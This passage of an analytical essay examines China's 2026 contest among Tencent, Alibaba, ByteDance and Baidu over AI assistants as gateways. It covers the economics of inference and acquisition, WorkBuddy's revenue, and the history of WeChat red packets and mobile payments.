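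The closest Chinese equivalent between large rivals is WeChat's arrangement with phone makers. On 4 June, Chang reported that WeChat was working with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo to let a phone's built-in assistant send WeChat messages and start voice or video calls. Honor had already introduced the feature on some phones through its assistant, Yoyo. Apple's Siri could already send WeChat messages, so the new part was Tencent opening up to China's own phone makers. Chang doesn't name Nubia among the companies.

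This arrangement is a modest version of an agent-to-agent request, since WeChat only carries out a fixed command and needs no agent of its own. It is also narrow, because a phone's assistant can start a WeChat call, but Chang describes nothing that would let it order a cake through a mini program. Four days later, Tencent published its rules for connecting mini programs to WeChat's own AI. So Tencent opened messaging and calls to the phone makers, but built shopping around Xiaowei.

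Tencent is also testing conversations between assistants inside WeChat. TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature that lets two assistants talk* (2026) describes a small test in September in which one person's Xiaowei could contact a friend's. Because both assistants belong to Tencent, no other company has to agree. Lau has also raised the possibility of charging merchants when Xiaowei matches a customer's request with their agents, which would give Tencent a reason to let in more outside agents.

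### Would the operating system become the gatekeeper?

Sang Jitao and Chen Jianguang, the two experts Xinhua quoted in February, expected agents built into the phone to replace ordinary apps as the gatekeeper.

虎嗅网's *微信6年来最大改版* (2026), a condensed version of the essay by 卫夕指北, argues that Xiaowei's real rivals are assistants like Siri and Google's Gemini, and that Doubao and Qwen are a lesser threat. The reasoning is good, though limited. A phone's own assistant can respond to a voice command or a button before the user has opened anything, so it gets the request first, whereas Xiaowei can help only once the user has opened WeChat. The phone's assistant also chooses which app to use. Someone who asks their phone for a taxi and gets one may not notice or care which company sent it, so ride-hailing companies would have to compete to be chosen by the assistant.

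But Sang's prediction depends on his condition that the agent controls where traffic goes. An operating system can send a request to an app, but it can't make the app fulfil it. The Doubao phone was the first serious test of this in China. ByteDance had the user's consent, the phone maker's help and a system-level permission, but it still had to switch off the WeChat functions within days. Phone makers that have since gained access to WeChat have it by agreement, for two functions that Tencent selected.

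Tencent's managers have turned this into a principle. The same essay reports that they think an operating system should stay neutral and shouldn't take over an app's functions without permission. This position is convenient for Tencent, since WeChat's relationship to its mini programs is much like an operating system's to its apps. If Xiaowei sends people to some mini programs and not others, developers could well ask Tencent to be neutral too.

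An app has more power to refuse an assistant if people can't do without the app. Hardly anyone in China would buy a phone that couldn't run WeChat, so a phone maker can't risk a long fight with Tencent. Most apps have much less power. If one ride-hailing company blocks the phone's assistant and another allows it, the assistant can send every passenger to the second company, and most passengers won't mind as long as a car arrives. The same is true of tea shops and cinemas. Sang and Chen are therefore probably right about easily replaced services, but wrong so far about WeChat. Many of those services also run inside WeChat, so Tencent can use Xiaowei to compete for the same requests.

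A regulator or court could change this balance by limiting an app's right to refuse. China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in effect since October 2025, has provisions that would help each side. It forbids companies to disrupt another company's online service or obtain its data by evading technical protections, which an app owner could use against screen control. It also forbids them to maliciously make their products incompatible with a competitor's, which ByteDance could use against a lockout. The legislature wrote these provisions for online services in general, not for AI agents. A case would probably depend on whether the court believed the app owner's security explanation.

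A 2020 judgment gives some idea of how a court might view these assistants. A court in Hangzhou ruled that two companies had competed unfairly by selling software that operated personal WeChat accounts automatically, and it awarded Tencent 2.6 million yuan. Merchants used the software to manage many accounts at once and send marketing messages, and it stored data about their contacts. An assistant that runs one errand for one person is much easier to defend than bulk marketing. But the court objected to the collection of data about other WeChat users who hadn't agreed to it, and an assistant that reads someone's chats on the screen faces the same problem.

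### Apple and Qwen

Apple controls the iPhone and its operating system, so it can decide which company's AI goes into them. For iPhones sold in China, it picked Alibaba. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the partnership in February 2025 and said Apple had talked to a number of Chinese companies first. Apple's plan to use Alibaba's Qwen in China also depends on Chinese regulators, who must approve generative AI services before the public can use them.

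Alibaba could supply the iPhone's model without controlling the gateway. Qwen would be in the phone itself, so nobody would need a voucher to install it. But if Qwen interprets a request and Apple's software then decides which app should handle it, Apple is the gatekeeper and Alibaba is a supplier. Apple would also decide how much of the conversation Alibaba could see. In the app Alibaba was paying people to use in February, Alibaba chose the delivery platform and the payment service itself. It would have that power on the iPhone only if Apple agreed to share it.

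Apple is also limited in what it can do inside other companies' apps, because Siri relies largely on functions that the developers choose to offer. If Meituan or Tencent offers few, Siri can do little in that company's app, whichever model interprets the request.

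## What a gateway could earn and what it costs to run

An assistant can lose money and still be worth running if it brings enough business to the rest of the company. When someone buys tea through Qwen, Alibaba can earn a commission on the order and a fee on the payment, and neither has to appear as income from the Qwen app. Super apps already work this way. Tencent lets people send WeChat messages for free and makes its money from adverts, payments and games in the same app.

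Inside Retail (2026) describes the February campaigns as attempts to make a chatbot a daily habit, since one that succeeded could grow into China's next super app. It compares the giveaways to the early subsidy wars between ride-hailing companies, which also paid customers, hoping they would keep using the service after the discounts ended.

A company may also fund an assistant to keep a rival from getting between it and its customers. A delivery platform that receives its orders through someone else's assistant sells less advertising and may have to pay the assistant's owner to be recommended. The return on a defensive campaign is the loss it prevents. Because that loss never appears in the company's results, the defensive argument is hard to disprove, and managers could use it to justify almost any budget.

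According to *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* (降噪NoNoise, 2026), Pony Ma told Tencent staff in November that AI could overturn even core businesses that looked secure, and called it a matter of life and death.

### What each company stood to gain or lose

Alibaba could turn conversations into income most directly. It already earns money from purchases on its platforms, so each additional order through Qwen brings in revenue from the first day. It also faced an equally direct risk, because people who shop through another company's assistant spend less time on Taobao, where merchants pay to be seen. 卫夕指北 recalls Tencent's managers saying earlier in 2026 that agents would affect e-commerce companies more. Tencent had an interest in saying so, but comparing prices across dozens of shops is a chore people would hand over to an agent.

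Alibaba could also profit from AI without owning the gateway, because it rents out computing and so earns from other companies' AI products as well as its own. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has set a target of more than $100 billion a year in cloud and AI revenue within five years. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimates that Alibaba has 42 percent of China's market for full-stack AI cloud services, according to 降噪NoNoise.

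On Tencent's November earnings call, Martin Lau said that WeChat's total income was several hundred billion yuan a year. He thought an extra 10 or 20 percent from AI would be a considerable sum, and expected the effect to become clear within six to twelve months. Part of it could come from the matching fees he has suggested charging merchants.

But Xiaowei could also reduce that income. According to *WorkBuddy存在感极强* (卫夕指北, 2026), Kenneth Fong, head of China internet research at UBS, suggested in a question on Tencent's August call that an agent might just take over purchases people already make themselves in mini programs, raising computing costs while adding few sales. Shorter shopping trips would also mean fewer views of WeChat's very profitable adverts. Tencent's advertising business made a gross profit of 22.6 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to 腾讯控股, so even a modest percentage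 fall would cost it a lot.

Lau answered by comparing AI to the shift from desktop computers to phones. WeChat multiplied the value of QQ, Tencent's older desktop-era messaging service, more than tenfold because Tencent designed WeChat for phones, and Lau thinks AI could do the same for WeChat. This is a fair reason to think Tencent can survive a change of technology, but it doesn't answer the question about adverts. Phones gave people many more occasions to open a messaging app, whereas an assistant is supposed to save them time.

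ByteDance sells its users' attention. Its apps took 41.8 percent of the time people spent in China's 50 most-used apps in August 2026, against 28.6 percent for Tencent's, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile that 降噪NoNoise cites. Doubao adds little to that total. *腾讯的AI闭环，在下一个WorkBuddy* (郝 and 黄, 2026) cites QuestMobile figures showing that the average monthly user opened Doubao 72 times in September and spent 132.5 minutes in it. That is less than four and a half minutes a day, and under two minutes per visit.

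The kind of adverts ByteDance sells between short videos would therefore earn little in Doubao. Doubao's advantage is that people tell it what they want. Someone who asks which pram fits in a small car is worth more to a pram shop than someone who sees its advert between dance videos. So ByteDance would lose out if people took such questions to Qwen and used Douyin only for entertainment.

Baidu's position was the most defensive of the four. It has long earned much of its money from adverts beside search results, and an assistant that gives one answer leaves less room for them. Baidu has no shopping platform on the scale of Taobao to make up the lost income. Putting Ernie inside the search app could keep people from leaving, but Baidu could lose an advert each time Ernie answers a search. This still made sense, since people who switched to Doubao would see no Baidu adverts.

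### A break-even condition

A company recovers what it spends on recruiting a user if:

**months the user stays × (commission + advertising + subscriptions − inference cost) > acquisition cost**

The bracketed items are monthly amounts per user. Inference cost is the computing cost of answering requests with a trained model, and acquisition cost covers vouchers, cash and publicity. The condition leaves out the cost of developing the model, which the company pays however many people use it.

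None of the four companies publishes all these figures for its assistant, so the example below assumes every figure except the number of uses, which is Doubao's measured average for September.

- **Acquisition:** 30 yuan, made up of a 25-yuan tea voucher and 5 yuan of publicity.
- **Length of stay:** 12 months on average, including people who leave at once.
- **Commission:** one extra order a month, from which the company keeps 3 yuan.
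- **Advertising:** 0.5 yuan a month.
- **Subscriptions:** one user in a hundred pays 30 yuan a month, which is 0.3 yuan per user.
- **Inference:** 72 uses a month at 0.02 yuan each, or 1.44 yuan.

The user brings in 3.8 yuan a month and costs 1.44 yuan to serve, which leaves 2.36 yuan. After a year that comes to about 28.3 yuan, so the company has lost 1.7 yuan on the user. Because the example is so close to break-even, the effect of changing one assumption at a time is easy to see.

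| Assumption | Starting value | Result if halved (yuan per user) | Result if doubled (yuan per user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra orders | 1 a month | −19.7 | +34.3 |
| Acquisition cost | 30 yuan | +13.3 | −31.7 |
| Length of stay | 12 months | −15.8 | +26.6 |
| Inference cost | 0.02 yuan per use | +7.0 | −19.0 |
| Advertising | 0.5 yuan a month | −4.7 | +4.3 |
| Subscriptions | 0.3 yuan a month | −3.5 | +1.9 |

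How much the company earns or loses on each user depends most on extra orders. Without them, a user brings in 0.8 yuan a month and costs 1.44 yuan to serve, so the company loses more the longer the user stays.

If a customer would have ordered the same tea in the Taobao app, Alibaba earns nothing extra when the order comes through Qwen, and it has to pay for the computing. Fong raised the same problem about Xiaowei. Alibaba's holiday totals count every order placed through Qwen, so they don't show how many were extra. An order that Qwen wins from Meituan does count as extra for Alibaba, even if people in China drink no more tea than before. The case for paying for a gateway therefore depends heavily on taking business from rivals, and the four companies can't all do that at once.

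Inference cost could also be higher than in the example. An agent that compares shops and fills in an order calls the model several times, while a simple question may need only one call. The company would lose money on the example user every month if inference cost more than about 0.053 yuan per use.

### The cost of an extra user

Each new WeChat or Alipay user costs the owner almost nothing to serve and may make the service more useful to everyone else. An assistant has neither advantage to the same degree. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026) argues that paying for traffic and then selling adverts worked in the mobile internet era because an extra user cost close to nothing. Every exchange with a large AI model uses computing, so more users mean higher costs.

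As evidence, it cites Tencent's results for the first quarter of 2026, the quarter of the red packets. Tencent's operating profit, excluding some one-off and non-cash items, was 75.6 billion yuan. Without its new AI products, it would have been 8.8 billion yuan higher, at 84.4 billion. The figures Tencent (2026) published with those results, and its later reports, show how this gap changed over time.

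| Quarter | Operating profit (billion yuan) | Without new AI products | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 69.3 | 71.9 | 2.6 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 69.5 | 76.5 | 7.0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 8.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 75.6 | 86.1 | 10.5 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 68.1 | 83.3 | 15.2 |

Tencent's new products in the first quarter were the Hy family of models, Yuanbao, the programming tool CodeBuddy, and two agents, WorkBuddy and QClaw. By the third quarter its list included Xiaowei and no longer named QClaw, so the last figure may not be exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

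The red packets explain little of this difference. Tencent's billion yuan would be about a ninth of the first-quarter difference, even if all of it counted as a cost of the new AI products. The difference had already reached 7 billion yuan before the campaign, and it kept growing long after the campaign ended.

The figures also don't show that computing for users is the main expense. 卫夕指北 points out that the new AI products reduced Tencent's third-quarter gross profit by only about 2 billion yuan. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing a service. Most of the 15.2 billion therefore came from costs deducted after gross profit, chiefly research and development, which rose 42 percent from a year earlier, while marketing rose 6 percent. The 2 billion already subtracts what customers paid for some products, so the computing itself cost more than that.

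This weakens Yicai Global's use of the Tencent figures. Much of the money went to developing models, which doesn't cost more with each new user. If anything, that is a reason to want more users to spread the cost. But Yicai Global's general argument still holds, especially for the companies with the most users. ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million users in September. At the 1.44 yuan per user per month assumed above, answering them would cost about 600 million yuan a month, or more than 7 billion a year.

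Free chats may cost a company more than the computing bill, because it could sell the same capacity to paying customers. Tencent's managers said in August that they could have resold some of the computing they had ordered a few months earlier at a profit of more than 30 percent, but that Tencent wouldn't do so. By November Tencent was giving more of its capacity to paying cloud customers, and its cloud revenue had grown 35 percent in a year.

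### How the companies answer

Cheaper computing could make a gateway profitable, but companies are also giving their assistants longer tasks, which could offset the saving on any given task. IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) reports that Hy4 flash, a small model that Tencent released in November, costs a twentieth as much per task as the full Hy4 on the company's internal test. In the example above, even halving the inference cost would turn the loss into a profit. However, 卫夕指北 observes that demand for computing in China has grown as models have become cheaper.

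Lower costs also tend to lead to lower prices. UBS analyst Xiong Wei estimates that Chinese companies charge developers around 10 to 20 percent of what international competitors charge for model access (Lucia, 2026, *Better Models Aren’t Enough*). Fong added that the time people spend on their phones has almost stopped growing. An assistant can therefore gain users' time mostly by taking it from other apps, some of which belong to the same company.

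Tencent has also limited how much computing its consumer assistant uses. Xiaowei runs mainly on a small model, and Lau has said that Tencent may move some of the work onto users' phones. Lau expected a version for all 1.4 billion WeChat users to cost less per quarter than Yuanbao did earlier in the year. Tencent hasn't published Yuanbao's cost, which may well include the red packets, so it is hard to tell how cheap that is. Heavy use never forced WeChat to offer a worse messaging service, but 降噪NoNoise says Tencent deliberately kept Xiaowei less powerful than Meta's Muse because of the cost of answering requests.

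A third reply is that the rest of the company can afford the losses while it waits. Tencent said in its first-quarter announcement, *Significant Progress in Hy Capabilities and Productivity AI Agents* (2026), that its core businesses were providing the cash to fund AI. That was true at the time. CIW's *Hy3 tops OpenRouter as Tencent’s AI architecture starts to deliver* (2026) puts Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, at 56.7 billion yuan for the quarter. By the third quarter it had fallen to minus 69.1 billion, mostly because Tencent paid for computing in advance. Without those payments, it would have been plus 16.9 billion.

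Lau compares this spending to building a factory that can produce for years. According to Eastmoney's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026), he expects equipment prices to remain high through 2027 and Tencent's finances to improve markedly from 2028. Tencent can probably wait that long, but the gain it hopes for from WeChat might not cover its current AI losses. If WeChat's yearly income were 300 billion yuan, a rise of 10 to 20 percent would bring in 30 to 60 billion before costs. In the third quarter, the new AI products were reducing operating profit at an annual rate of about 61 billion yuan.

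### The turn to paid and workplace products

The companies have also looked for customers who will pay for the AI itself. By May 2026 ByteDance was reportedly preparing subscription tiers for Doubao. *China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026) links the plan to the cost of computing, after daily use had risen to more than 100 trillion tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number roughly measures how much work it does.

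Subscriptions would help only if many more people paid than the example assumes. At 30 yuan a month, almost 5 percent of users would have to subscribe just to cover the cost of inference for everyone, and more if subscribers used the assistant more heavily than other users. Charging also risks sending people to a free assistant soon after the company has paid to attract them.

Office workers are more promising customers because an employer can weigh the price against hours saved. ByteDance launched Doubao Work on 25 August. According to Yicai Global, the agent is closely tied to Lark, ByteDance's workplace software. It divides a job into steps and can operate a computer across several programs if the user allows it. Alibaba combined three workplace agents, QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun, into Qwen Office. Tencent moved QClaw, which operates computers remotely, into the same organisation as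 WorkBuddy.

WorkBuddy, launched in March, has become the largest of these products by most published measures. It grew out of CodeBuddy, whose developers had worked inside customers' offices to find out what they needed. WorkBuddy does similar work for people who don't write code and produces finished documents or other files. It had 32.35 million monthly users in September, more than three times as many as the next office AI product, according to the QuestMobile data that 郝 and 黄 cite. They also cite the research firm Analysys, which recorded 46.55 million website visits for Qwen Office that month and 30.39 million for Doubao Work. Those figures suggest the others were catching up, though they can't be compared with WorkBuddy's user count because one person can make many visits.

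ByteDance announced at 19:57 on 18 November, three minutes before Tencent's earnings call, that Doubao Work had passed 8 million daily users and 2 billion yuan in annualised revenue from businesses. Lau then told investors that WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and annualised revenue of over $500 million, or roughly 3.4 billion yuan. WorkBuddy's third-quarter revenue was more than five times that of the second, and 60 percent of China's 100 largest companies were customers.

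The revenue figure makes WorkBuddy's business look somewhat better than it is. Tencent scaled up the previous seven days' income to a full year. As 卫夕指北 notes, that week fell around the release of Hy4 and the end of a free offer on 15 November, when spending may have been unusually high. The $500 million is also gross revenue. WorkBuddy runs many models from other companies, and Tencent hasn't said how much it passes on to them.

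Even so, WorkBuddy handles the cost problem much better than a free chatbot. People can start for free, and heavy users buy more tokens, so Tencent's income rises with the computing they use. Lau said some users spend as much as 40,000 yuan a month. In August Tencent's managers said the gross margin on paying users was already close to that of its cloud business as a whole, although free users lowered the overall figure. CIW reports that more than 80 percent of paying users stayed in the first quarter, very early in the product's life.

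Free use is still a large part of the total. WorkBuddy's users consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 10 million for each daily user. Its revenue comes to about 1.4 US cents per million tokens. Some people are evidently paying a lot while most pay little or nothing.

WorkBuddy is also a long way from covering Tencent's AI losses. At the November rate it would bring in about 850 million yuan a quarter before costs, while the third-quarter difference was 15.2 billion. Further growth depends on businesses that have rarely paid much for software. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the AI company AInnovation, told Yicai that Chinese companies were not yet fully in the habit of paying for software as a service, and that AI would have to cut their costs to win them over. Lau was more hopeful, partly because customers can't pirate a service that runs on Tencent's computers.

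TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026) reports that Tencent had substantially cut its spending on Yuanbao and was now trying to improve the app's abilities rather than add users. Lau said Yuanbao had not succeeded as the company had expected. Tencent was also building a gateway for office work. On 29 October it introduced Buddy One, which uses WorkBuddy as a single starting point for Tencent's documents, meetings and other work products, and can connect to outside agents. But 降噪NoNoise reports that WeCom, Tencent's messaging app for businesses, keeps its own AI assistant, which controls whether WorkBuddy can see sensitive information such as chat records.

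## How earlier red-packet campaigns spread mobile payment

Tencent had needed to get WeChat's users to try a new product before. When it launched WeChat Pay in August 2013, hundreds of millions of people talked on WeChat but paid with Alipay. Alipay had nearly 300 million verified users by the end of that year, and China Internet Watch (2014) reports that they made more than 100 million payments by phone during the next Spring Festival holiday. Tencent tried building WeChat Pay into the taxi app Didi, which had little effect, according to KrASIA's *WeChat Pay's Surprise Attack on Alipay Shows Tencent's Way of Product Design*, and then added red packets in January 2014.

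### From a gift to a payment account

Caixin's *Tencent, Alibaba Take Their Rivalry to the Giving of Virtual Hongbao* (2016) explains that only users who had linked a bank card to WeChat could send a red packet. When the recipient tapped the packet, the money went into their WeChat balance, where they could keep it or spend it through WeChat. According to TechNode (2015), they needed a linked card to move the money to a bank or to accept a gift above a certain size. People who linked a card just to collect a gift could then use it for other WeChat Pay purchases and send packets to friends who had not yet set up a payment account.

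In group chats, red packets became a game. The sender chose a total and a number of shares, and the first people to tap got one each. *Gift Contagion in Online Groups* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes how WeChat set the size of each share at random, between almost nothing and twice the average of what remained. If someone split 10 yuan five ways, the first person could get anything up to 4 yuan, though the average share was 2. The whole group could see who had received what, and WeChat labelled the biggest share "Luckiest Draw".

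Because each person's share was random, the researchers could measure how receiving money changed what people did next. They studied 36 million packets in groups with 3.4 million users, from October 2015 to February 2016. For each extra yuan someone received, they sent an average of 0.18 yuan back to the group within a day. Most of this effect came from more people sending packets, and whoever received the largest share was especially likely to send the next one. The effect was stronger in family groups than among classmates, and stronger for older recipients.

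This is good evidence that gifts led to more gifts, but the study didn't measure whether they led people to link cards. The researchers chose groups that were already exchanging a lot of packets, so many members had presumably linked a card before the study began. They also compared people who received more with people who received less, so the 0.18 yuan figure doesn't measure the effect of receiving a gift versus receiving none. The team's earlier study of 61 million group packets, *Online Red Packets* (2017), found that a packet of 100 yuan or more drew in about 0.3 more senders than a smaller one sent in similar circumstances. That result is less convincing because it relies on matching similar packets rather than on random variation.

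The usual figures for the 2014 holiday are 8 million people and 40 million packets. Pekingnology gives both, as does Girault's (2015) report for the news agency AFP, *China's Web giants do battle over 'hong bao' ahead of New Year*. These figures are consistent with what Tencent disclosed at the time. Xiang (2014) reported on 4 February, during the holiday, that 4.82 million people had taken part on New Year's Eve and that the average packet contained 10.7 yuan. Xiang also doubted a rumour that WeChat Pay had gained 100 million accounts.

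It is less clear how many of the 8 million linked a card. Pekingnology says that more than 8 million did, while Girault says only that they exchanged packets. Some recipients may have left a few yuan in their balance, and Xiang pointed out that people still had time to activate their accounts. Even if all 8 million linked a card, they were only about 3 percent of WeChat's 270 million monthly users, so the first campaign was quite small. It also cost Tencent little, because people were giving away their own money.

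### The 2015 gala and the Pearl Harbor remark

Tencent reached far more people in 2015 by putting its red packets on the Spring Festival Gala. At certain times during the show, viewers could shake their phones for a chance to win one. TechNode reports 11 billion shakes and 500 million yuan in cash and coupons from businesses such as JD.com and Huawei. Lu (2021), in *How WeChat redefined rituals in a digital multiplatform age*, reports 1 billion red-packet transactions that night, 25 times the total for the 2014 holiday.

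None of these figures is a count of people. Yuan and colleagues repeat a report that 55 percent of the Chinese population exchanged packets that day. That would be about 750 million people, but WeChat had a little over 400 million users at the time, according to Girault.

The number of linked cards is also uncertain. KrASIA's *The next generation of internet giants take center stage* states that 200 million users linked a card in the two days after the gala. But TechNode, writing nine days after the show, called the figure a rumour about the whole holiday and added that WeChat denied having disclosed it. The total could plausibly have reached 200 million by the following year, though not necessarily within two days. South China Morning Post's *WeChat red envelopes help drive online payments use in China* cites an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies who put WeChat Pay at more than 400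 million users in mainland China that year.

In 2015, a new version of Alibaba's Alipay let people share its red packets on rival Tencent's WeChat, which blocked them within 12 hours, according to *China Trade News* (2015). Tencent called the packets a security threat. Ten years later, it similarly pointed to security checks when the Doubao phone assistant had problems on WeChat.

Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, compared WeChat's red packets to the attack on Pearl Harbor. Many later accounts repeat the remark without giving a source. The best sources are two reports from February 2015. *China Trade News* reported on February 5 that Ma had called the previous year's packets a "sneak attack on Pearl Harbor", and Girault quoted the words "Pearl Harbour-like attack" on February 18. Neither report says on what occasion Ma made the remark. ChinesePod's *Red Envelope Wars and What Pokemon Go Has to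 Do with CNY* links it to Tencent's 2015 campaign, but *China Trade News* had printed it about two weeks before that year's gala.

The same Chinese newspaper article described Alipay's 2015 campaign as an attempt to win the "Battle of Midway", eleven years before the analyst whom Semafor quoted in February 2026 used the comparison. Alipay survived despite not winning in 2015.

### Alipay's answer and the market shares

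Alibaba replaced Tencent as the gala's interactive partner for the 2016 show. IMD reports that Alibaba paid $41 million for the role and worked with more than 40 sponsors to give away $123 million. Viewers tapped their phones 324 billion times, and 79 million people won money.

Many people already had Alipay accounts, but they had few friends on it to send money to. So Alibaba added a game in which users collected five lucky cards. According to ChinesePod, they could get the first three by adding ten friends on Alipay, but had to trade with friends for the other two. The game outlasted the gala deal, and TechNode (2019) reports that it had more than 450 million participants three years later. But it gave people a reason to contact each other on Alipay only once a year, whereas WeChat users had a reason to do so on WeChat every day.

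Alipay's lead shrank considerably over these years.

| Period | Alipay's share of mobile payments | Tencent's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2014 holiday | — | 4% | Girault |
| Early 2015 | 82.6% | 10% | Girault |
| End of 2015 | 68% | 20% | Yuan and colleagues |
| End of 2016 | — | about 40% | Yuan and colleagues |
| 2019 | 54.5% | 39.5% | Yuan and colleagues |

The figures come from several sources that may define the market differently, so only the large changes are informative. The largest was in 2016, when Tencent's share roughly doubled even though Alibaba had the gala. The 2015 show may have helped WeChat Pay, but the television slot can't have been the main factor in the contest. *China Trade News* had expected red packets to help each company where it was weak but hardly change the market. It was wrong about the market, though the two companies did have opposite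 weaknesses, as it said.

A better explanation for Tencent's growth is that people kept using WeChat Pay after the holiday. They sent 1.4 billion packets on China's equivalent of Valentine's Day in August 2015, and 2.2 billion at the Mid-Autumn Festival that September. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) cites a count of 46 billion over six days at New Year 2017, up 43 percent from the year before. Recipients could spend the money on cinema tickets, train journeys or taxi rides without leaving WeChat.

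Yuan and colleagues also connect red packets to the rise in Tencent's market share from 10 to about 40 percent, because users had to link a bank account to send them. But they took the market shares from press reports and say only that WeChat's success "may" have depended on one gift leading to another. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of red packets from several other causes, including taxi subsidies in 2014 that went only to passengers who paid with a particular wallet. Alipay was also spending heavily to get shops to accept payment by scanned code, which probably made paying by phone more familiar to everyone.

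Nobody can say, then, how many people would have joined WeChat Pay without the packets. *从硅谷到春晚* (2026), a column for the technology site 钛媒体 by a writer who signs as growth_hacker, finds the same gap in public reviews of Chinese subsidy campaigns from 2014 to 2026. The reviews count the users who joined and sometimes those who stayed, but rarely estimate how many would have joined anyway. If a campaign brings in 10 million users and 6 million of them would have joined within three months without it, the company has gained only 4 million, and the cost per additional user is two and a half times the cost per user counted. The columnist recommends withholding the offer from a random group, often about 5 percent of eligible users, and comparing them with the users who received it a month or two later.

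### Baidu, Kuaishou and Douyin

Later sponsors of the gala paid more than Tencent had and got less for it. Baidu sponsored the 2019 gala and gave away 1 billion yuan in red packets with the state broadcaster. Caixin's *Baidu Plays Catch Up on Mobile With Super App* (2019) puts the cost of the campaign at 1.9 billion yuan. Baidu (2019) reported that its main app had 174 million daily active users in March, up 28 percent, or about 38 million, from a year earlier. Even if the campaign brought in all of them, Baidu paid 50 yuan for each new user, and the real cost must have been higher because the app would surely have gained some users without it.

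*Baidu Posts First Quarterly Loss Since Listing* (Liao, 2019) reports that Baidu lost 327 million yuan that quarter. According to *Baidu announces management shift and share buyback amid first quarterly loss* (KrASIA, 2019), Baidu's finance chief, Herman Yu, still called the campaign a success because it had increased traffic to the company's apps. It may have, but people don't need their friends to use the same search engine, so new users had little reason to bring in others once Baidu stopped paying.

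Kuaishou, a short-video app, had a more demanding goal for 2020. It had 200 to 210 million daily active users (DAU) in December 2019 and wanted to reach a peak of 300 million before the holiday and an average of 300 million three months afterwards, according to a report cited by TechNode (2019). Kuaishou (2020) gave away 1 billion yuan during the gala and counted 63.9 billion "engagements". Four weeks later, it announced that its DAU had exceeded 300 million in early 2020 (CnTechPost, *Kuaishou says its daily active users has exceeded 300 million*, 2020).

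That announcement came too early to show whether Kuaishou met the three-month target, and it doesn't distinguish a peak from an average. The pandemic makes it even harder to credit the gala with the increase, because Wuhan's lockdown began the day before the show and people across China then spent weeks at home with their phones.

Douyin came closest to repeating what WeChat had done. Its owner, ByteDance, launched Douyin Pay in January 2021, and Douyin sponsored that year's gala in place of the shopping platform Pinduoduo, which faced a public backlash over the deaths of two workers. Caixin's *ByteDance’s Douyin Tapped as Sponsor for China's Biggest Annual TV Event* (2021) puts the deal at 1 billion yuan, and Douyin promised viewers another 1.2 billion in red packets. TechNode (2021) immediately noted the similarity to WeChat Pay, and the South China Morning Post thought that, judging by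 history, the money would be well spent.

About 580 million people opened Douyin's main app on the night of the gala, according to figures from the research firm Jiguang cited by China Internet Watch, which adds that retention was less satisfying. Douyin Pay also had less new to offer users than WeChat Pay had in 2014. China already had 801.7 million mobile payment users by June 2020, according to South China Morning Post, and Alipay and WeChat Pay led the market. Most of those users could already make the same payments without linking a card to Douyin. Alipay and WeChat Pay still account for more than 90 percent of the market.

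### Whether a chatbot has an equivalent

George Chen, a technology analyst at the Asia Group in Hong Kong, said of the 2026 campaigns that "history is repeating," in an NPR report that Michigan Public carried. He argued that Alibaba and Tencent's rivalry over payment had helped China's e-commerce grow quickly, and he thought the new competition would be good for innovation. Barbara Li, a lawyer at Reed Smith, draws a similar comparison in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, crediting the 2015 phone-shaking campaign with helping to speed up the shift to mobile payment.

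Chen's claim is about the growth of an industry, so it could be right even if no company keeps the users it pays for, since people who learn to shop with one assistant may later shop with another. But it is easy to overstate how much the red packets contributed to the growth of mobile payment. Chinese mobile payments came to 7.77 trillion yuan in 2014, six times the previous year's total, according to figures that Girault cites. At 10.7 yuan each, the 40 million packets of that holiday would have been worth about 430 million yuan, or less than 0.01 percent of that year's total. The packets could have had a larger effect by leading people to open accounts, but Tencent still had only a tenth of the market a year later, so most of the early growth came through Alipay, for other reasons.

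Any company hoping to copy WeChat's success would also need an equivalent of the linked bank card. People had to link a card only once and could then use it for later purchases. Downloading a chatbot is easier than linking a card, but it is also easier to undo, because someone who deletes the app may lose only a few old conversations.

The nearest equivalent is a payment method set up for an assistant. In June 2026 Alipay began testing a version of its app with an assistant called Abao, and WeChat Pay launched its card for AI agents the next day. Jiemian's *微信支付宝打响AI支付战* (2026) reports that users link this card to WorkBuddy and then approve each purchase with a password. It quotes an investor, Guo Tao, who describes the card as a separate wallet for errands, isolated from the user's main account. Both products arrived four months after the holiday. In February Qwen could charge the Alipay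 accounts that many people already had, so buying the tea was easy, but it gave them little new to set up and keep.

Linking an account also does less on its own to get people to use it than the WeChat story suggests. The columnist growth_hacker gives the example of China's private pension accounts, which banks promoted heavily after the scheme went nationwide in December 2024. Bank staff had quotas for new accounts, and middlemen offered to supply accounts for 70 to 150 yuan each. But only about 22 percent of the people who opened an account paid anything into it. WeChat accounts were different because they often held money from the start and their users knew people to send money to.

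The hardest part of WeChat's red packets for a chatbot company to reproduce is the reason they gave users to recruit others. Nobody could send a packet to a relative who wasn't on WeChat, whereas a chatbot answers a question equally well if nobody else in the family uses it. Tencent tried to make up for this in 2026 by bringing Yuanbao into group chats, and Alibaba rewarded people for inviting friends. But Alibaba paid for those invitations, while WeChat users were still sending billions of packets with their own money three years after the feature appeared.

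People can also switch between assistants without asking anyone else to do the same. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver interviewed by NPR, ordered a free milk tea through Qwen and then went back to Doubao. People could also use several competing payment services, a practice known as multi-homing, which helps explain why WeChat Pay grew so much without driving Alipay out.

Chatbots do better on everyday usefulness, because people have questions every day and an assistant can help from the first conversation. But a free rival can usually help too, so people don't necessarily have a reason to use the chatbot that gave away the tea over another one. Shopping might tie people more firmly to a particular assistant, because each can order only from the services it connects to.

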